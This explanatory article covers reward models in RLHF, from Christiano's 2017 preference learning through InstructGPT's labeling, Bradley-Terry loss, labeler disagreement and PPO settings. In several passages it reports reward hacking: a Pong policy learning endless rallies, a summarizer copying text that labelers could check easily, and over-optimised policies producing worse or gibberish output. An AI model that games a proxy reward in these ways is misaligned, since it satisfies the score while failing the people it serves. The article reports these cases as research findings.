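# Reward Models for Helpfulness and Instruction Following in RLHF

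## Learning a reward from comparisons, 2017 to 2021

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating how good the response is. Researchers train it on comparisons, which record the response a person preferred out of two or more. They then use it to train a language model. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It started with simulated robots and video games in 2017 and moved to text in 2019. OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and Meta used it in 2023 to train Llama 2-Chat.

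GPT-3 needed the extra training because it had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, not to follow instructions. OpenAI attributed much of GPT-3's bad behaviour to this objective in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT. One test prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. In the sample that OpenAI published, GPT-3 replied with four more requests to explain things to a 6 year old: gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Those requests are a reasonable guess at the next lines of a web page. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

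### Why people compare responses

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write one down for most of what people ask of a language model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the wording a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their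 better models.

Demonstrations are another option, but people can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a one-legged robot through one.

The obvious way to judge a model's output is to grade it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Good labelers (the people paid to judge) often used the scale differently. When scores clustered at 7 and 8, simple strategies could fool the quality checks. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the changing samples. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, though they carry less information than ideal ratings would. Christiano and colleagues also tested both formats, using a program in place of the human to rule out labeler error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies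 a lot, but neither format was consistently better on Atari games.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

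where $\sigma$, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If A is behind by 1, its chance is 27%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form of the same model, in which each response has a positive strength $e^{r}$ and wins in proportion to its share of the total. Scores of 1 and 0 mean strengths of about 2.7 and 1, and 2.7 out of 3.7 is again 73%. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

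Training uses the known choices to estimate the unknown scores. The network scores both responses, and the loss (the quantity that training lowers) is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

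The formula depends only on differences between scores, so only those differences can be learned from the data. If two answers to the moon-landing prompt score 3 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 2 and the predicted preference at 88%, so both sets of scores fit any comparison between those answers equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged, for any number of responses. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't establish that the first response is better. The offset between prompts comes from the network's initialisation and how it generalises. Researchers usually pick a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

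Multiplying the scores changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling a gap of 1, for example, raises the predicted chance that people choose the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. The gap measures how reliably people choose one response over the other. If everybody slightly prefers A, the model assigns a large gap even though A is only slightly better.

Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but real people misclick at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the exact curve matters less than it seems, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is clearly enough for picking the best of several samples,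 but it seems less obviously enough for reinforcement learning, which averages rewards over many responses and so also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the action is a response. Suppose a policy answers the moon-landing prompt with a plain explanation half the time and with a list of further requests the other half. (A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses.) Training tries to raise a number called the *reward*, which in this example is 1 for the explanation and 0 for the list. The algorithm samples responses, scores them and shifts probability toward those that did better than expected, so after some rounds the split might be 70 to 30. The text experiments below all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO),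 which makes these shifts in small, limited steps.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually comes first. For example, a labeler writes a good explanation of the moon landing, and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. Stiennon and colleagues criticized this approach because the objective doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from an unexpected synonym, and because it trains the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones.

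The last piece is a brake. A reward model has only seen certain kinds of text, and a policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores for nonsense. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute it, take each response, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these using the new probabilities. If the policy still splits 50 to 50, as it did at the start, the divergence is 0. At 90 to 10 it is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. The reward used in training becomes

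$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\rho$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each response its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything sums to 1. In the two-response example, $\beta = 1$ gives a split of 73 to 27 and $\beta = 0.5$ gives 88 to 12. With no penalty at all, the explanation would take everything. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined does no harm here, because adding it to every response for a prompt cancels in the rescaling.

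### From backflips to summaries

Learning from human preferences predates 2017, but that year Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind reduced the human feedback it required enough to make it practical for modern deep networks. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the system fitted a reward network to the choices so far and used that network's output to train a policy, which produced new clips to judge. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots, without access to the true reward.

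The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method learned substantially on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. The human-feedback results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Most strikingly, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, in under an hour, though nobody had a reward function for this behaviour.

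In the same experiments, when the reward network was trained only on comparisons of clips from early in the policy's training, it captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The model continued excerpts from books, and labelers chose the best of four continuations so that they could compare several after reading the excerpt once. With four options, the formula divides each response's strength by the sum of all four strengths, and with two it reduces to Bradley-Terry. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style. Labelers preferred the new model to the untuned one 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description.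 The paper also used the KL penalty in this setting. In its samples, the cheerful model trained without the penalty repeated "easily easily easily" and similar gibberish.

Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained by imitation. But labelers could also check copied sentences quickly, and the researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favor text that was easy to check instead of the quality they wanted. This is an early case of a reward model that predicted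 labelers' choices well but failed to capture what its designers intended.

Stiennon and colleagues treated that failure as a data quality problem. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, which made poor work easier to catch. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on comparisons of its outputs, then optimised the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. Later work kept this sequence. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

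People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written originals 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Length explains part of the advantage, since the new models wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length people still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news. Training the policy too hard to raise the score eventually made the summaries worse. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain over imitation came from using comparisons and how much from careful human work.

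### A working meaning for "helpful"

A summary has a fairly clear purpose, but a general assistant gets requests of every kind, so somebody has to tell the labelers what counts as better. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for missing details when it needs them, and ideally it redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting a better way to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. Honesty covers accurate information and calibrated confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Harmlessness includes avoiding offensive content and declining to help with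 dangerous acts.

These aims can conflict, most clearly when someone wants help hurting another person, and Askell and colleagues expected good behaviour to be a compromise. They also used "helpful" in two senses. Their notes for everyday use are about doing the task, while an appendix defines helpfulness as trying to do what is in people's best interests. A labeler comparing two responses can judge how well each does the task much more easily than whether it tries to serve people's best interests. Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the more helpful and honest response, which combines two of the three aims in a single choice.

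They also tested when training on comparisons helps. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging summaries, models trained to rank responses did much better than models trained by imitation. The two methods differed little on pass-or-fail tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code passes its tests. Overall helpfulness seems to come in degrees, while keeping an answer to "a few sentences" is closer to pass-or-fail.

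In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adopted the terms "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", and used "helpful" to mean that the model should help the user solve their task. They took their training method from the two earlier OpenAI papers on text and applied it to the mix of requests that customers were sending to GPT-3's successors.

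## How InstructGPT's reward model learned to score helpfulness, 2022

Customers rarely phrased their requests to GPT-3 as instructions, so OpenAI needed a model that could follow instructions before it could collect many of them. Labelers wrote the prompts for this first model. Some prompts were any task the labeler thought of, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses described by applicants on OpenAI's waitlist. OpenAI trained the model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it to customers in early 2021. The people who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, supplied most of the prompts for the reward model.

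Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from labelers. They removed near-duplicates, limited each customer to about 200 prompts, and kept any customer's prompts from appearing in both the training and test data. Playground users saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed.

Generation tasks, such as writing a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, made up 45.6% of the customer prompts. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. The rest were rewriting, summarization, classification and a few smaller categories. Most of these tasks have no single right answer, but about 26% of the training prompts contained an explicit constraint, which a reader can often check directly. At least 96% of the data was in English.

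### The labelers and their rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Customers' prompts could touch on politics, sex or violence, so the screening test concentrated on sensitive material. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement, so they partly selected people who already judged responses the way they did.

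Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine responses. Most came from models trained only by imitation, and some from models already trained with PPO. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, and then ranked the whole set. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped them from the reward model's training data.

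Ranking lets labelers produce many comparisons while reading few responses. Ranking four responses to a prompt gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,207 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

### What "helpful" meant

OpenAI told the labelers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order. The researchers wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but putting them first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. Different applications tolerate different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. A labeler who followed the training order would presumably have ranked a competent answer to a harmful request above a refusal,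 and the reward model would have learned to score the answer higher.

The labeling instructions printed in the paper come from the final evaluation. The team revised the instructions throughout the project, so the printed version is only a rough guide to what labelers read earlier. In that version, a helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It is clearly written, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly. It doesn't assume that "the president" means the US president. It asks for clarification if an instruction is too confusing.

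The same document included rules for trading off helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers were to prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not involve a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

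Small choices in the instructions given to labelers can affect how the finished model responds. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that labelers had favored hedged responses and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they didn't test the explanation.

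### From a ranking to a loss

As in the summarization work, the team replaced the language model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

$K$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and the sum covers every pair in which the labeler ranked $i$ above $j$. There are $K(K-1)/2$ such pairs, and dividing by that number keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

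Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the network currently scores them 1.2, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.8. These scores wrongly place C above B.

| Pair (better response first) | Score gap | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| A, D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B, C | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
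| B, D | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| C, D | 1.4 | 80% | 0.22 |

The average loss is about 0.37, and the misordered pair contributes more than a third of the total. Swapping the scores of B and C would lower the average only to 0.34, because a correct order with a gap of 0.2 is still a low-confidence prediction.

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the network gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.55 for B and C but only 0.12 for A and D. Together, the six pushes raise A and B and lower C and D, which moves B and C toward the right order. A real training step can't set these four scores separately, though, because it changes weights that the network uses for every prompt. The scores of other responses therefore move too.

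Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. The network overfitted, meaning it fitted the training data but did worse on new examples. The pairs from one ranking are closely related. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled data uses it for eight separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in a single batch element, so that each response contributed to only one update. This also took less computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. A batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons.

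The InstructGPT team trained the reward model for only one epoch, or one pass over the data, because more passes quickly caused it to overfit. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much less, and changing it by up to 50% made little difference.

### Size, starting point and zero

The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters, but the reward model used to train it has 6 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. The instability mattered because OpenAI also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value function, a network that predicts future reward. The larger size would also have required far more computing power. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies, so OpenAI used a single one for policies of all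 three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters).

The paper gives two accounts of where this network came from. According to the main text, it started from the supervised fine-tuned model with the last layer removed. According to an appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, such as reading comprehension and science questions, a choice made "mostly for historical reasons". The appendix is probably more accurate because it is more specific about the final model. The choice of starting model seems to matter little, since the researchers got similar results from plain GPT-3 and from the supervised model.

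Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so before reinforcement learning the team shifted all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration across all prompts, but not necessarily above what a labeler would have written for that particular prompt.

### Accuracy and agreement

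Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned general preferences or the habits of particular labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

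The labelers themselves agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate set of people from the same two companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to be what produced the agreement. (The paper calls these people "held-out labelers", but the 69.6% figure comes from the left-out groups of ordinary training labelers.)

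The reward model is right about 72% of the time, so it predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would. How much a model could improve on this depends on how labelers' disagreements are distributed, not just on their average agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of labelers would choose the same response. Two random labelers would then agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), and a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Now suppose that labelers agree completely on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. They would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could do better than about 73%. The reward model could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or about 12 points short of it.

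People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how chatbots should use remembered facts about a user, ten people repeated their own comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. These results come from only 75 comparisons on a different task. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) cites agreement between annotators as low as about 65% and attributes it to ambiguous questions. By these standards, OpenAI's labelers were fairly consistent.

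Reward model scores can also be useful without being very accurate on single pairs. When the team chose among versions of its supervised models, the average reward predicted human preferences better than the usual measure, loss on held-out demonstrations.

Neither accuracy nor agreement can reveal a mistake that the labelers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could cause such a mistake by pushing many labelers' judgments in the same direction. More labels wouldn't cancel the error, and high agreement might even hide it. They have proposed tests but haven't yet collected data. InstructGPT's labelers showed little sign of such stress in a survey. Of the 19 who answered, 18 said the work was enjoyable and engaging, though unhappy labelers may have been less likely to answer.

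### Guessing what the user wanted

The labelers couldn't ask customers what they meant by their prompts. OpenAI told the labelers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Even a clear prompt doesn't show what the answer is for, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labelers could misjudge what the user intended.

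People other than the labelers and end users also influenced the training data. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The customers who wrote the prompts were often building products for other people, and a company might want to keep users on its platform longer than those users would like. OpenAI employees supplied the first names on the customer waitlist, which biased it toward their networks.

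In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much missing background changes a judgment. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. A language model classified 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. They generated plausible background for such queries and showed it to some of the human judges.

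When the responses were held fixed, giving judges the background raised their agreement by about 3 to 5 points. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the background never changed which of two models won more often. When the models also received the background before answering, the winner changed in two of the three comparisons. This suggests that knowing the user's situation helps more in writing a good response than in choosing between two generic ones. Because the background was invented, the experiment can't show how often judges misread a real user.

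Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, compared users' ratings with onlookers' ratings. Thirty-nine people chatted with language models and rated the conversations, and others then rated 96 of the same conversations as if they had been the user. Users liked a conversation more when they felt that the model's style matched their own. The onlookers' ratings of the match had no clear relationship to the users' ratings and only a weak one to how much the users had enjoyed the conversation. In one conversation, the user's preference rating was 1 out of 5 while the onlookers averaged 3.67. Asking someone to imagine being the user clearly isn't enough to recover the user's opinion. However, this is a small study of casual talk, where taste matters a lot, and onlookers can probably judge a summary or a piece of code more reliably.

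### When judges disagree

To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each of most comparisons. If that contractor preferred a short answer and half of the other labelers would have preferred a long one, the data contains only the preference for the short answer. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a score that they all share.

Later datasets with several judges per comparison suggest that much of the disagreement between judges isn't noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found clearly opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In the samples they read to find the causes, length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements and underspecified prompts to about 20%. Outright errors contributed to 14% in the sample from one dataset and 24% in the sample from the other. On a prompt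 about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the judges split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the majority's choices. The models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when the judges had disagreed as when they had agreed. For one model, trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when the judges agreed and 1.22 points when they disagreed.

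What does a single score converge to when people really do want different things? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an old voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to another response:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

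where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version. Training stops when no small change to any score lowers the loss. At that point, each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent equals its actual win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the responses with higher actual win rates must have the higher scores.

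For example, suppose five judges compare three responses. Three judges rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and it gets the highest score. Most judges preferred A to B, but B is the only response that nobody ranked last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics of the Borda count have long said that this rewards bland options.

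The result also depends on which responses are in the set. Without C, A would win 60 to 40. If C is a clumsier paraphrase of B, adding it has changed the winner. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so this could plausibly happen in a ranking of four to nine samples.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that these users are 80% of the total and value an answer at 0.9 if it mentions the grant and 1 if it doesn't, while the other 20% value it at 1 with the grant and 0 without. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.92 and leaving it out 0.80. But votes record only which answer each user prefers, not how much it matters to them, so leaving the grant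 out gets 80% of the votes and a fitted reward about 1.4 higher.

The same paper proves that the learned order does match the order of average value if disagreement is spread equally over all responses, as ordinary random error would be. It also proves that no method can guarantee the right order in general from comparisons alone, however many there are. The size of the possible loss therefore matters, since a wrong order may harm users very little or a great deal.

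Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much value users can lose in the worst case. In their model, each user privately values every response between 0 and 1 and compares responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a factor $\eta$ for how decisively people choose. At $\eta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. *Distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model delivers. If each user supplies one comparison, any training method has some population where the distortion is at least about $\eta/2$. At $\eta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so users get roughly 40% of the value possible. For RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially if the policy has to stay close to its starting model. These populations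 are built to be difficult, so the bounds don't measure how much real users lose.

Real reward models can't score every response independently, which creates another problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, with fixed features and one trained layer, can give a lower score to the response that every judge prefers. The same weights affect the scores of many other pairs, so the best overall fit can get this pair wrong. InstructGPT's reward model could adjust its features during training, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

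Collecting more comparisons from each judge would help. With only one per person, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split between two strong and opposite preferences. Under some assumptions, two per person are enough to tell them apart.

Another approach is to train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response, so that it can represent disagreement among labelers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models were used to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from hidden causes, such as which of the two a labeler was judging. The estimates rose, as they should, when the two kinds of comparisons were mixed without labels. On the helpfulness comparisons alone, one version gave an estimate of 11% and another gave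 37%, so the method is better at detecting disagreement than at measuring it.

InstructGPT's results suggest that differences between labelers weren't a large problem on its prompts. The reward models were less than 3 points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers they hadn't learned from. The separately hired labelers also preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. But these labelers came from the same companies as the training labelers and were also guessing what strangers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues left open how the models would do with broader groups of users or on prompts where people disagree. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve more weight than averaging would give them.

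## How InstructGPT was trained on the score with PPO, 2022

Once the reward model could score any response, OpenAI no longer needed a labeler to read each one. The last stage of training used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues started the policy from a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned for two passes over the labelers' demonstrations, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. They kept an unchanged copy of this model as the reference for the KL penalty.

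### One training step

Each episode begins with a random customer prompt, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old. The policy generates a response of up to about 1,000 tokens, sampling each token from its current probabilities. The reward model then takes the prompt and the complete response and returns one score. The episode ends there, without a user reply, so a response gets no reward for making the rest of a conversation go better.

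The KL penalty applies at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the starting model gives it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.41. InstructGPT's KL coefficient was 0.02, so the deduction is about 0.008. A token that has become less likely since the start of training adds a small bonus instead. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up, and the total deduction is 0.02 times the log-probability ratio of the whole response.

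Suppose response A scores 1.5 and has a log-probability ratio of 20. The penalty is 0.4, which leaves 1.1. Response B scores 1.7 but has a ratio of 40, so its penalty is 0.8, which leaves 0.9. The reward model rates B higher, but the penalty reverses the order. A log ratio of 20 means the response has become about 485 million times more likely, but in a response of 100 tokens, this takes only a 22% rise in the probability of each token.

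A single net reward for 100 tokens doesn't show which of them helped. For this, PPO uses the value network, which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.8 before a token and 1.0 after it, and the token's own penalty is 0.01. The token then did better than expected by

$$\delta_t = -0.01 + 1.0 - 0.8 = 0.19$$

At the last token nothing is left to predict, so the reward model's score takes the place of the second prediction. The *advantage* of a token combines its own surprise with the later ones:

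$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the value network's next prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the reward predicted beforehand. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because the reward depends on how the rest of the response happened to be sampled. Values in between trade bias against noise. InstructGPT applied no discount for delay, so a score that arrives 100 tokens later counts in full.

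Starting the value network as a copy of the reward model makes sense because a network that can rate finished responses already has most of the ability needed to predict what rating a partial response will get once it is finished.

Finally, PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others. If $w_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, the algorithm maximises

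$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but going further gains nothing. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. The limit isn't a hard wall, since updates aimed at other tokens can still push this one past it.

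The clip and the KL penalty both compare the current policy's probabilities with those of an earlier version of the model. The clip uses the policy from just before the current round of updates and limits how much that round can change it. The KL penalty uses the starting model and limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. Without the penalty, thousands of small clipped steps could still carry the policy far from the starting model.

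### The full objective and its settings

The version of the model that Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT had one more term, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\!\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the score minus the KL penalty, as before. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets how much weight this text gets. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain PPO models that OpenAI trained for comparison.

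| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.02 |
| Pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ | 27.8 |
| Clip range | 0.2 either side of 1 |
| Episodes (one prompt, one response) | 256,000 |
| Distinct prompts | about 31,000 |
| Batch | 512 episodes, in 8 minibatches of 64 |
| Pretraining examples | 8 for each episode |
| Reward model and value network | 6 billion parameters each |

The run therefore has 500 batches and about 4,000 updates, and each prompt comes up roughly eight times, with a fresh response each time. Training uses each response for one update and then discards it. The coefficients 27.8 and 0.02 multiply quantities on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

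The researchers chose several of these numbers by trying alternatives and asking people to rate the results. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a batch of 512 did best among sizes from 64 to 1,024, and training beyond 256,000 episodes didn't help. Minibatches of 32 were slightly better than 64, but 64 made better use of the hardware. Without the pretraining term, every run of the two smaller models diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008.

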